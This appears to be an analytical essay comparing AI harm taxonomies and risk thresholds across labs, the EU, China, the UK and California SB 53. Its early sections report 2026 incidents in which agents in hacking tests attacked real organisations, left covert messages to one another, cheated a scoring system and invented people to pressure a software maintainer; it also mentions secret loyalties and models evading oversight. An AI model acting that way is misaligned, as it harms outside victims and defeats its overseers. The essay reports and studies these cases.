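The first objection is a reason to give coups less priority now, but it is weaker against the third route, which only requires one group's models to be far more capable than everyone else's. The second objection is right about much of the problem, since a benchmark is the wrong tool for deciding whether a president's emergency order is legitimate. But a secret loyalty is a property of a model, and outside auditors could develop tests for it by planting loyalties in practice models and seeing whether their methods find them. They could also test whether a model will help an executive hide its use from the board. The conflict over sharing is real, but limited access for auditors seems a better compromise than wide release.

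### Two incidents in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents taking hacking tests attacked real organisations without anyone telling them to. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were supposed to work separately, but they found ways to leave one another messages. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents did and why (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). According to Greenblatt's summary, about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board. They found a way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it.

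The second incident happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, so they had not escaped from anything, unlike OpenAI's agents in the first incident.

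In both incidents, people had asked the models to hack something and had removed safeguards so that the models could do it, but the agents attacked targets outside the exercise. No person intended the damage, so neither incident was misuse in the usual sense. To decide whether a similar case is misuse or misalignment, an investigator has to know what the user authorised. Suppose a firm tells an agent to get a competitor's prices by morning, and the agent breaks into the competitor's computers. This is misuse if the firm expected the break-in and looks more like misalignment if it didn't, though the record of the agent's actions could be identical in both cases.

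OpenAI's description of the break-in changed as it learned more. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called it "an unprecedented cyber incident" and stressed how capable the models were. By 26 August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) treated it mainly as misalignment and a warning about loss of control. This change led OpenAI to build an evaluation of how often a model attacks the surrounding systems during a hacking exercise, which a test of hacking skill alone would not have measured. OpenAI found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT.

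But calling the incident misalignment can obscure the part people played in it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a monitoring tool alerted the company on 27 June and that staff on call decided not to stop the evaluation. OpenAI had also given the agents tasks that none of its models had solved. By the MIT definitions, the attack was an intentional act by an AI system, because breaking in was an expected result of pursuing the test answers, while the staff's mistakes were human and unintentional. Any scheme that allows only one cause per incident has to leave out either the AI's act or the staff's mistakes.

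Anthropic had trouble deciding what its models had intended when they attacked real systems in separate pre-release tests. An outside partner had built the tests, and a setup error gave the models internet access. The company first described three of these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had said they thought everything was simulated. It later reran parts of the tests, changing the evidence the models saw. Anthropic (2026) found that Mythos 5 usually kept attacking as the signs of a real target became clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise allowed the attack. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that it had no permission.

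Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, which it counts as misalignment. As at OpenAI, the new diagnosis led to new tests, including one that could not be solved inside the permitted area. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models. These percentages come from a simulation, so they may not predict how the models would act against real targets.

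In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) instead calls such cases "genie behavior", after the spirit that grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted. The term fits both incidents well, and people can use it without settling what the model believed. But it doesn't help an evaluation team determine who should have prevented the harm.

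### Why Anthropic raised its misalignment rating

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report rates four dangers: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and two kinds of chemical or biological weapons development. It doesn't rate hacking, apparently because the company doesn't consider hacking catastrophic enough by itself. Yet Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" because of hacking incidents, mainly those in the UK tests.

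This was possible because Anthropic defines misalignment by what happens inside the model, regardless of the kind of harm that results. The definition, as thezvi quotes it, covers any computation that could influence the model's output and that either conflicts with the company's rules for Claude's character or would be found unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable by a fully informed, reasonable person. An agent that invents people to deceive a software maintainer can easily meet that definition. The incident therefore counted as evidence about how Claude behaves when left to pursue a goal, even though Anthropic had nowhere to record it as a cyberattack.

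The company thought its formal argument probably still supported "very low", but chose "low" because it had become less certain. It had not yet read the transcripts of the UK tests, which took place after the report's cut-off date of 15 July. Leaving the tests for the next report would have followed the timetable more strictly, but would have given readers less information.

Still, the rating rose because of who caused the harm. If a criminal had directed Mythos 5 to do the same things, the incident would have been misuse, and Anthropic would have had no cyber rating to raise. The misalignment rating can't substitute for one, because it doesn't measure how much Claude could help a criminal who knows what to ask for.

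The August report also narrowed Anthropic's sabotage category by excluding honest mistakes. In February, the category had included models that inadvertently raised the risk of catastrophe through mistakes in high-stakes work. An agent that carelessly ruined an important safety experiment would have fitted only the February category. Thezvi objects that much of the damage at OpenAI was incidental to what the agents were trying to do, and that a threat model focused on intentional harm will miss such cases.

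## Dividing harms by who is hurt

A team that classifies harms by who is hurt first lists the people, groups or interests that an AI system could damage, such as patients, children, privacy or elections, and then works out how the damage could happen. This kind of scheme easily covers harms that are hard to place in one based on capabilities or attackers. For example, a hiring tool that ranks women below equally qualified men needs no dangerous ability, and usually nobody intended the result. Regulators and academics classify harms this way more than developers do, partly because the law already protects many of the interests listed.

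### Two early lists

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) sorted threats by the kind of security they endanger. Digital security covered automated hacking and imitated voices, physical security covered drones and sabotaged vehicles, and political security covered surveillance, propaganda and faked video. These categories describe what people stand to lose, but the report covered only cases in which someone deliberately undermines another's security. It left out accidental harms such as biased algorithms. It also left out mass unemployment and races between competitors to cut corners on safety, though it called such threats "real, important, and urgent".

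*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, covers many of these missing harms. Malicious use is only one of its six areas. The others are discrimination, exclusion and toxicity; information hazards, such as leaks of private data; misinformation; harms from the way people interact with chatbots; and a group that includes job losses and environmental damage. A model that works less well for some social groups counts as harmful on this list, even if it works well on average and nobody misuses it.

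Slattery and colleagues chose a later version of the list as the starting point for MIT's AI risk database, partly because other researchers cited it so often. The list doesn't sort harms purely by victim, since "misinformation" describes the model's output and could hurt a patient, a voter or an investor. But Weidinger and colleagues did argue that measuring these risks requires the fair inclusion of affected communities. Dividing harms by victim has a practical advantage here, because a team can interview people who lost a job to a biased tool more easily than it can interview terrorists.

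### The EU's long list and short list

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code applies to the most advanced models and contains two lists of risks. The long list covers risks to five protected interests: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Its examples include major accidents and risks to privacy, non-discrimination, democratic processes, the environment and animal welfare. The short list has four "specified" risks: CBRN attacks or accidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

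Developers must do much more about the risks on the short list. They must assess all four specified risks for every model the chapter covers and define measurable tiers for each risk based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier the model hasn't reached. For the long list, they compile risks that might apply to their model and decide for themselves which are "systemic", the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the same division between risks developers must always assess and risks they are expected to identify.

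The definition of "systemic" removes many harms from the long list. A systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. Because of the first condition, a process that began with who is hurt ends up depending on what the model can do. For example, if a cheap model from three years ago can violate someone's privacy just as badly as a new one, a developer can accept that the harm is real and still conclude that it isn't systemic.

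Civil-society groups contested this while the Code was being drafted. In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), CDT objected that the draft's main list omitted discrimination and privacy, although the Act gives both as examples. A joint letter published by CDT the same month criticized the draft for including fundamental rights only "on an informational basis". The final Code partly met these objections by requiring developers to consider fundamental rights when they compile their list, but discrimination and privacy are still only examples.

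The drafters had a reasonable case for keeping the list short, because nobody can write a test for "risks to society as a whole". Still, the list seems likely to determine what companies measure. For instance, the four categories in OpenAI's framework for regulators are the four specified risks.

### China's three classes

China's scheme is broader and less binding. TC260, the country's cybersecurity standards committee, published *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) in September. It is guidance, not law, but a legal scholar interviewed in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) expected regulators to judge companies against it. Companies have had some say in what it measures. Alibaba and Huawei contributed to the previous version, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank.

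The framework has three classes of risk. Inherent risks come from flaws in models, algorithms, data and computing equipment. Application risks arise when people use or misuse AI. This class now has separate entries for AI agents and for "embodied" AI such as robots. Derivative risks are effects on social structures, the environment, culture and ethics, including the possibility that AI escapes human control.

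Only the last class is organised by what gets damaged. The other two are organised by where the trouble starts, though their lower-level entries include particular victims, such as people about whom a model produces false information, workers injured by a robot, and people who become emotionally dependent on a machine that acts like a human. One entry covers countries that use export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software, so the victim is an AI industry, presumably China's. An American evaluation team would be unlikely to list its own government's trade policy as an AI safety risk. Any list of victims depends on whose losses its writers care about, which is easier to notice when someone else wrote the list.

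The framework also calls for grading risks by the setting in which people use the AI, its level of intelligence and the scale of use, and matching precautions to the grade. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* dates the grading principles to the 2025 version. Grading by scale accounts for how widely a system is used, which capability thresholds handle badly. A mediocre AI tutor used by 80 million schoolchildren could get a higher risk grade than a brilliant model used by forty physicists.

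But a developer testing a model before release doesn't know how many people will use it or for what. Grades based on use therefore suit a company launching a product better than one training a model. Testing also lags behind the taxonomy. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), an official from a centre under China's internet regulator said the country urgently needed routine specialist testing to detect contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of models' guardrails.

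### From categories to test questions

*AILuminate* (2025), a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, classifies harms partly by who is hurt. It sends a chatbot prompts designed to get dangerous, illegal or undesirable answers in 12 hazard categories, which fall into three groups. Physical hazards, such as violent crime, child sexual exploitation and suicide, could injure someone directly. Nonphysical hazards, such as defamation and breaches of privacy, do psychological, social or economic damage. Contextual hazards depend on the situation, as with medical advice that would be fine from a doctor who had examined the patient.

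AILuminate covers far more kinds of victim than a typical frontier framework, and a company can run it on any chatbot. However, it tests safeguards, not maximal capability. One of its 12 categories is weapons capable of mass killing, but the result doesn't measure whether a novice could have used the chatbot's answer.

The most detailed list of victims comes from Khan and Prithula (2026), in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*. They argue that who caused a harm matters mainly for blame, while who suffered it matters more for how serious it is. They sort 66 harms into 11 categories, and separately divide victims into seven classes:

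| Victim class | Examples |
|---|---|
| Individuals | Living people; dead people whose identity someone misuses |
| Groups and communities | Ethnic groups, patients, online communities |
| Institutions and organisations | Courts, companies, cities |
| Non-human life | Animals, crops |
| Natural systems | Forests, oceans, the climate |
| Built and technological things | Roads, software, electricity supply |
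| Abstract and social constructs | Scientific method, democratic norms, languages |

A team can use the taxonomy to check a plan it has already made. Khan and Prithula give the example of a university that uses AI to grade essays and assign students to courses. The usual checks cover data quality, bias and security. The taxonomy also covers students' loss of control over decisions, stress from unexplained judgements, and declining trust in the university's degrees.

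The paper's evidence that its categories are the right ones is weaker. Khan and Prithula rated how strongly 11 ethical theories would condemn each category, then reported a statistically significant consensus for every one. But the figures are consistent with a test of whether the average rating is above zero, where zero means the theory is neutral. They assigned the ratings themselves and gave no zeros, so the result was almost guaranteed. They also describe the categories as mutually exclusive, yet political oppression appears in two of them. People designing tests can use the list to think of harms to cover, but not to decide which harms matter most.

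### The UK institute changes its victims

On 14 February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute had listed effects on society among its subjects since its founding in 2023. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. The team's subjects include fraud and the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse.

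The government changed which victims the institute covers by changing which actors it studies. A pensioner who loses her savings to a cloned voice is now clearly within its remit. A man whom a biased model wrongly refuses a loan isn't, though he may lose as much money, because no criminal caused his loss. The boundary isn't strict, since the institute has continued to study people who rely on chatbots for emotional support, who may not be victims of any crime.

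There are sensible reasons for the narrower remit. The institute has access to classified information and police expertise that few other evaluators have, while universities and equality regulators can study bias without either. This division of work succeeds only if those other bodies get enough access to the models.

The work on child abuse also ran into a legal obstacle, because making an image of child abuse is a crime in Britain even when the purpose is to test a safeguard. In November 2025 the government proposed changing the law to let authorised testers check whether models could produce this material. Until such a change takes effect, a developer in Britain can include child abuse imagery in its taxonomy and still be unable to run the most direct test for it.

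### Grok and the holiday photograph

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot made by X's owner, xAI, to undress women in photographs or put them in bikinis. A new feature let users edit any picture on the network with one click. A woman could post a holiday photograph and find an altered version underneath it, where her friends and employer could see it.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 images out of 4.6 million, so the figure for children rests on only about a hundred images. The group didn't examine users' requests, so it couldn't tell how many images altered a real person's photograph without consent. The New York Times separately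 estimated that Grok produced about 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days. The two counts measured different things, but either would make this one of the largest known cases of harm from a single AI product.

X restricted the feature to paying users on 9 January. Five days later it announced it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. The European Commission and Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened investigations that month under laws on online platforms rather than rules for AI models.

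xAI had a frontier safety framework, the Risk Management Framework it published in August 2025. It dealt with malicious use and loss of control. Under malicious use, it concentrated on requests that carried a real risk of more than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or attacks on critical infrastructure. No number of humiliating pictures would meet those conditions. xAI's usage policy did forbid pornographic depictions of real people, so the company had recognised the harm. But it had a rule for users, and no published level of failure at which it would withdraw the feature.

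xAI had also signed the safety chapter of the EU Code. The Code's long list explicitly names both child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent, but neither is a specified risk. The company could have argued that undressing someone in a photograph wasn't specific to the most advanced models, since specialised "nudify" apps had done it for years. That would have been a fair reading of the Code, and it would have excluded the very harm that the Code's authors had thought to mention.

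Tests of Grok's ability to edit images would have shown little new. The difference was that the tool was free, was available alongside millions of photographs of real people, and published its results where the victims' acquaintances would see them. A team that started with the woman and her holiday photograph would probably have found the problem in an afternoon, using pictures of adult volunteers and a few dozen obvious requests. AILuminate has categories for sex crimes and sexual content, but it might not have helped because it tests only text.

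### Harms outside the model

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to judge a whole system from a test of one part. They argue that risk comes from the combination of software, hardware and a company's decisions, so testing models in isolation can't answer every safety question. X's decision to put an edit button beside every photograph is a good example. The paper also has a separate category for "emergent social phenomena", such as addiction to AI. Miles Brundage was also the lead author of the 2018 report, which set aside most harms without an attacker.

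Dividing harms by victim helps a team notice these effects but doesn't make them easy to test. Suppose a chatbot is pleasant company, and 3% of its users gradually stop seeing their friends. Each conversation might look harmless, and the damage would appear only after months of use. Khan and Prithula call the delay "manifestation latency", and separately describe harms that are minor one at a time but severe when repeated across a population. Finding either kind requires following people over time, preferably alongside a similar group who don't use the product.

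The EU Code makes some allowance for this. It covers models rather than finished products, but tells developers to consider the software around a model where they can reasonably foresee it. It also requires monitoring after release and suggests consulting vulnerable groups. These measures could detect a harm like the one in the chatbot example, but only after it had begun.

### Catastrophes without victims

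Classifying harms by victim works best when the victims already exist and can complain. A team that builds its list of victims from complaints, lawsuits and incident reports will find many cases of defamation but none involving engineered viruses.

A broad interest such as public health includes pandemics, but it also includes bad dietary advice, and it gives the team no reason to start with the virus. These schemes fix the problem by adding categories that aren't based on who is hurt, such as the EU's four specified risks and AILuminate's weapons category. The additions are sensible, but they mean that the rarest and worst harms are on the list because experts put them there, not because the team started by asking who could be hurt.

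Abilities that hurt nobody by themselves are even harder to classify by victim. Recognising a test or carrying out a plan over several weeks harms no one directly, but either ability could contribute to dozens of later harms. The Code lists 14 capabilities separately as "sources" of risk, including long-term planning and evading human oversight. China's framework includes models that deceive evaluators or refuse to shut down among its inherent risks, a category that doesn't require a victim. A programme organised only by victim would have to test for these abilities repeatedly under different headings, or more likely would not test for them at all.

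### One act, several victims

A single act often hurts several groups, which Khan and Prithula call multiplicity. A sexualised picture of a local councillor harms her directly. It may also frighten other women out of standing for office and leave voters less sure which pictures of politicians are real. A scheme based on victims can record all these harms, but a team that adds up the entries will exaggerate some of them.

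Suppose a hacker uses a model to lock a hospital's computers and steal the records of 1,000 patients. All of them wait longer for treatment, have their privacy violated and later lose money to fraudsters. If separate teams report 1,000 victims each under health, privacy and economic security, the total looks like 3,000 people. The teams should record all three kinds of harm, but there were only 1,000 patients and one attack. Under this count, the attack would look three times as widespread as a fraud that cost another 1,000 people their life savings, only because it fits more headings.

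Splitting an act between categories can also hide how much damage it does. Suppose a company acts when expected losses under any heading exceed €100 million. An attack that costs €60 million in medical care, €50 million in fraud and €40 million in lost work would stay below the limit under every heading, although it costs €150 million in total. The European Commission text says its five types of risk can overlap, and it requires developers to judge the overall systemic risk as well as each risk separately, but it doesn't specify how to add the risks up.

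The simplest remedy is to record each incident or threat model once, list all its victims under that entry, and calculate totals from the entries. Test results can also be double-counted. If a company uses one persuasion test to rate the danger to elections, teenagers' mental health and fraud victims, three low ratings are only one piece of evidence, and a flaw in that test would make all three wrong.

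## Deciding which harms are serious enough to test

However a team divides harms, it ends up with more of them than it can test. MIT's database held 1,725 risks by March 2026, while the laboratory trial that CSIS cites needed 153 participants to study part of one. OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and the state of California have each published inclusion criteria that determine which harms get that much effort. The criteria share much of their vocabulary, but a few words in a definition can mean that a harm meets one set and not another.

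### OpenAI's five criteria

Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets all five of these criteria:

| Criterion | OpenAI's wording | A harm it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | There is "a causal pathway for a severe harm in the capability area", and frontier AI opens it | A danger that nobody has thought of yet |
| Measurable | OpenAI can build or adopt tests of "capabilities that closely track the potential for the severe harm" | Help with nuclear weapons, which nobody can fully study outside classified settings |
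| Severe | The area contains at least one "plausible threat model" that "would create severe harm" | Sexualised pictures of real people, such as Grok's |
| Net new | Without frontier AI, the outcome "cannot currently be realized as described" using existing tools, such as those of 2021 | A forged school certificate, which anyone with photo-editing software could already make |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | The severe harms are "immediately felt", or "inevitable due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate" | Pupils slowly getting worse at writing essays, which schools can notice and correct |

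The nuclear example follows OpenAI's explanation, and the other examples apply its wording to cases it doesn't discuss. A footnote defines severe harm as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or economic damage of "hundreds of billions of dollars". A cyberattack that killed 300 people and cost $20 billion would not meet this definition, even though it would be a national disaster.

OpenAI applies the criteria to whole areas of capability, so an area included because of a larger harm can bring smaller ones with it. Hacking qualifies because of its worst plausible scenario, and the resulting tests also give some warning of attacks on single hospitals. Image editing has no obvious scenario in which thousands die, so the framework gives OpenAI no reason to measure it, even if people use it to humiliate many others.

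Requiring a harm to meet all five criteria shortens the list more than any single criterion would. If each criterion kept 70% of the candidates and the criteria were independent, only 17% would meet all five. The real criteria overlap, so the true figure would be higher, but a harm that is alarming on four criteria is still excluded if it fails the fifth.

"Measurable" differs from the other four because it depends on the state of the science as well as on the harm. In 2025 OpenAI split up its old "model autonomy" category, partly because of this criterion. AI self-improvement stayed on the tracked list, as a plausible, net new and potentially irremediable risk with its own evaluations. Long-range autonomy and self-replication became research categories because their threat models weren't mature enough. Requiring measurability makes sense for a threshold, since a company can't promise to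 act at a level it can't detect. It would be a bad way to decide what to study, because a harm that nobody can measure would then stay unmeasurable. OpenAI's research categories are meant to prevent this, but they can do so only for the harms that OpenAI includes in them.

The requirement of a plausible pathway drew a broader objection. The 2023 framework explicitly allowed for "unknown unknowns", and the 2025 version dropped them. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called it "doomed" to defend only against dangers that someone can describe in detail, especially when models can act on their own. If the first case of a danger is a catastrophe, waiting until the danger is known to revise the framework could be too late. But nobody can write a test for a danger without some description of it, so a category for unknown dangers would do little unless the company also paid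 people to look for them.

### Meta's outcomes

OpenAI says that Meta's framework, published two months earlier, partly informed its criteria. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) lists four criteria: plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. The last two nearly match OpenAI's wording. Meta defines "catastrophic" as "large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible harmful effects", without a numerical threshold. It has no separate criterion for measurability, but it counts a harm as plausible only if testers can simulate at least one scenario for it, which has much the same effect.

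The main difference is what the criteria apply to. Meta starts with outcomes it wants to prevent, works back to the scenarios that could produce them, and then asks which abilities a model would need. One outcome is a fully automated break-in at a large company with good security. In the scenario that leads to it, an attacker holds the company to ransom or steals its most valuable designs, for much less than such an attack would cost on the black market. The model would need to solve difficult hacking puzzles as reliably as a professional.

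Meta gives two reasons for working in this order. First, capabilities change with every generation of models, while the disasters worth preventing stay much the same, so the thresholds should last longer. Second, this order stops a company from restricting a model merely because it has a skill that could be misused. A model that is very good at chemistry but gives no real help with any of the weapons scenarios would pass.

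The outcomes have lasted less well than Meta hoped. The second version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, added loss of control as a third area. It also changed the outcome about break-ins, which now covers targets with ordinary security and requires large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. The change is an improvement, since most hospitals and town councils don't have excellent security. But it shows that a list of outcomes also depends on what people can imagine when they write it.

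Meta is unusually open about what its criteria leave out. The second version acknowledges that some catastrophic harms may "unfold gradually or be partially remediable". It says these harms are still serious but leaves them to other safety processes. So if the criteria omit a harm, an evaluation team at Meta can't conclude that the company considers it minor.

### Anthropic weighs harms against each other

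The "Threat model criteria" appendix to Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report lists the considerations Anthropic uses to prioritize harms. A harm doesn't have to meet all of them. The first is a combination of high potential damage and high likelihood. A footnote links this to expected damage, which is the probability of each harm times its size, added up over all the harms. A 1 in 1,000 chance of ten million deaths has the same expected damage as the certainty of 10,000 deaths. Anthropic sometimes makes rough estimates of this kind and sometimes reasons informally. It doesn't publish a numerical ranking, so outsiders can't check where a particular harm ranked.

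The method can include threats that hurt nobody directly. Anthropic gives priority to versions of sabotage that could raise the chance of a global catastrophe by half or more. If the catastrophe has probability *p* and would do damage *D*, its expected damage is *pD*. Raising the probability to 1.5*p* adds 0.5*pD*, so the expected damage from the sabotage is about half that of the catastrophe itself. A small rise in a very large risk can therefore outrank a certain but limited harm, such as political bias in a chatbot's answers, which Anthropic leaves to other research.

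The second consideration is whether AI plays a clear role in creating risk beyond that of other technologies and background conditions. A murderer's use of a chatbot to look up train times would get low priority on this basis. The third is whether the scenario passes "sanity checks considering historical analogies". Attacks that have been rare or done little damage in the past get lower priority unless there are specific reasons to think AI will change the pattern. A plot to poison a reservoir, for instance, would need such a reason. An engineered pandemic, which has no precedent, would need one too, and Anthropic evidently thinks there is one. Priorities therefore depend as much on this exception as on the historical record, and applying it requires judgement.

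Finally, Anthropic considers whether work on one threat would help with others, and whether a threat would be hard to anticipate. The case for prevention is stronger when there is less warning. Job losses from AI would rank lower by the second measure, because economists can observe them as they begin and Anthropic has a separate project that tracks the use of AI at work.

Anthropic's version is better than OpenAI's "instantaneous or irremediable" because a company deciding whether to test before release needs to know whether it could notice the harm and respond in time. A slow harm can go unnoticed for years, and a fast one can be easy to spot and reverse. But Anthropic can weigh its considerations as it likes, so an outsider can't show that it has wrongly left something out, whereas anyone can argue with OpenAI over whether a harm meets a stated condition.

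Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in its plain sense and gives "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples. It says this is not the definition in California law, which it addresses in other documents.

### California's 50 people and $1 billion

The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk", assess their models for it and report the results. The definition has two parts. The first sets the size: a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, from a single incident. The second limits how the harm can happen. The model has to do one of three things:

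- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The size limit is far lower than OpenAI's. "Hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, which is 200 times California's figure.

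| Document | People | Money | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | The worst plausible scenario in an area of capability |
| Meta, both versions | No figure | No figure | An outcome |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No figure | No figure | Damage weighted by likelihood |
| SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property | A single incident |

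The list of routes excludes harms that easily meet the size threshold, and it doesn't include manipulation. Suppose a hospital chain uses a model to set drug doses, and one faulty update kills 60 patients in a night. The deaths would probably fall outside the definition because the model didn't help with a weapon or evade anyone's control, and a fatal mistake by a human pharmacist wouldn't normally be murder or assault. A human-led cyberattack that caused $3 billion in damage would probably be excluded too, if the hackers supervised the model throughout. That is odd, since the law's opening findings mention "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking".

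SB 53 also has three explicit exclusions. The first covers information that the public can already find "in a substantially similar form" without a foundation model, such as a poison recipe copied from a textbook. It is less clear whether this covers a working protocol that a model pieced together from forty papers, since only the individual facts were public. The second covers lawful federal activity, such as a lawful military strike planned with a model's help. The third covers harm from a model combined with other software when the model didn't materially contribute, such as a factory explosion caused by a faulty control program that included a chatbot unrelated to the fault.

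The words "single incident" do the most to exclude diffuse harm, meaning damage made of many small events. Suppose AI agents defraud 400,000 people of $5,000 each:

400,000 × $5,000 = $2,000,000,000

The total is twice the $1 billion limit. But if every victim is a separate incident, each incident is only $5,000, and none would reach the limit however many more victims there were.

A prosecutor might argue that the campaign was one incident, especially if a single instruction set off all the frauds over a weekend. The statute's definitions don't settle the question. Even if the campaign counted as one incident, the agents would have to have worked without meaningful human oversight. A gang could steal the same $2 billion and fall outside the definition if its members approved each list of targets.

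The same fraud falls below OpenAI's threshold for a different reason. OpenAI doesn't require a single incident, but the fraud's $2 billion is 1% of $200 billion, the lower end of "hundreds of billions". Reaching that total at $5,000 each would take 40 million victims. Meta, however, lists large-scale scams among the outcomes it wants to prevent. Its scenario covers automated targeting, grooming of victims and movement of money, and includes "significant financial loss to individuals or organizations" without requiring one large event. Swindlers look for victims on Meta's social networks and messaging services, which may help explain why it included scams. Fraud fits Meta's criteria well enough, since the loss is immediate and the victim may never recover the money.

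SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", including a loss of control that injures or kills even one person, so the state will have records of accidents well below the 50-person limit. But the law provides for annual review only of the definitions of who it covers ("frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer"), not of the definition of "catastrophic risk". That definition may also spread. Ziosi (2026) reports in *Trust but Verify* that the law has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

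Small changes can matter when a company copies a legal threshold into its own documents. OpenAI's framework for regulators gives the threshold as more than 50 "fatalities", while the law also counts serious injuries. An attack that killed ten people and maimed 200 would meet the law's threshold but not OpenAI's. The company's definition uses the word "including", so it could still cover such an attack, but a team working from the summary might not realise that the attack has to be covered.

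### "Net new" and the attacks of autumn 2026

In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described a wave of AI-assisted attacks that is a good test of the "net new" criterion. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in such attacks since September. Attackers were pairing automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and thought good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

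The attacks could meet the criterion even though criminals were breaking into computers before 2021 and the attackers used known methods. OpenAI's wording compares outcomes, "including at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost", and Meta's has almost the same clause. A known method can therefore produce a net new outcome if it becomes cheap enough.

Suppose one attempt at a break-in cost $2,000 of a skilled person's time in 2021 and costs $20 now, and that one attempt in 500 succeeds. In 2021, a gang with $100,000 could make 50 attempts and had about a one-in-ten chance of breaking in at all. With the same budget, it can now make 5,000 attempts and expect ten break-ins, even though no step in the attack is new.

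The attacks therefore meet the full "net new" criterion, but testers who remember only its two-word label will reject them. A team can avoid this mistake by recording the scale, the attacker and the cost in its threat model before it applies the criterion. "AI helps criminals send malicious email" will look old to any reviewer, but a reviewer can compare "Three people with no hacking experience attack 5,000 firms in a week for $100,000" with 2021.

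The choice of baseline year also matters. Suppose each of five successive models raises a novice's chance of carrying out some attack by two percentage points, starting from 1%. A team that treats the previous model as an existing tool could pass all five, because each adds little to the one before. Compared with 2021, though, the fifth raises the chance from 1% to 11%. OpenAI's fixed date prevents this drift. Meta's first version referred to existing tools and resources without giving a date. Its second also prevents the drift, by comparing the outcome with what is possible "without access to general-purpose AI".

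A weakness of a fixed baseline is that the criterion will exclude fewer harms over time. By 2030, almost anything a model does may be impossible with 2021 tools, including things that every free model can do. The attacks of autumn 2026 already involve cheap open models, which no company can recall. A developer testing its newest model on these attacks should probably compare it with both 2021 tools, to see how much the danger has grown, and current open models, to see how much its release would add.

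Meeting the "net new" criterion wouldn't be enough to put these attacks alone on a list, because they must also be severe, and a wave of preventable break-ins would cause far less than hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks hacking anyway because of the worst attacks it can foresee. The NCSC's finding about good security practice also suggests that the people who run the computers could do much to prevent these break-ins, which is a reason to improve defences in addition to testing models.

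### Three decisions on persuasion

OpenAI, the European Union and Google DeepMind reached different decisions about persuasion within half a year, which shows how much these decisions depend on the criteria. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The EU Code, published in July, made harmful manipulation one of the four risks that developers must always assess. In September, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for models with "powerful manipulative capabilities".

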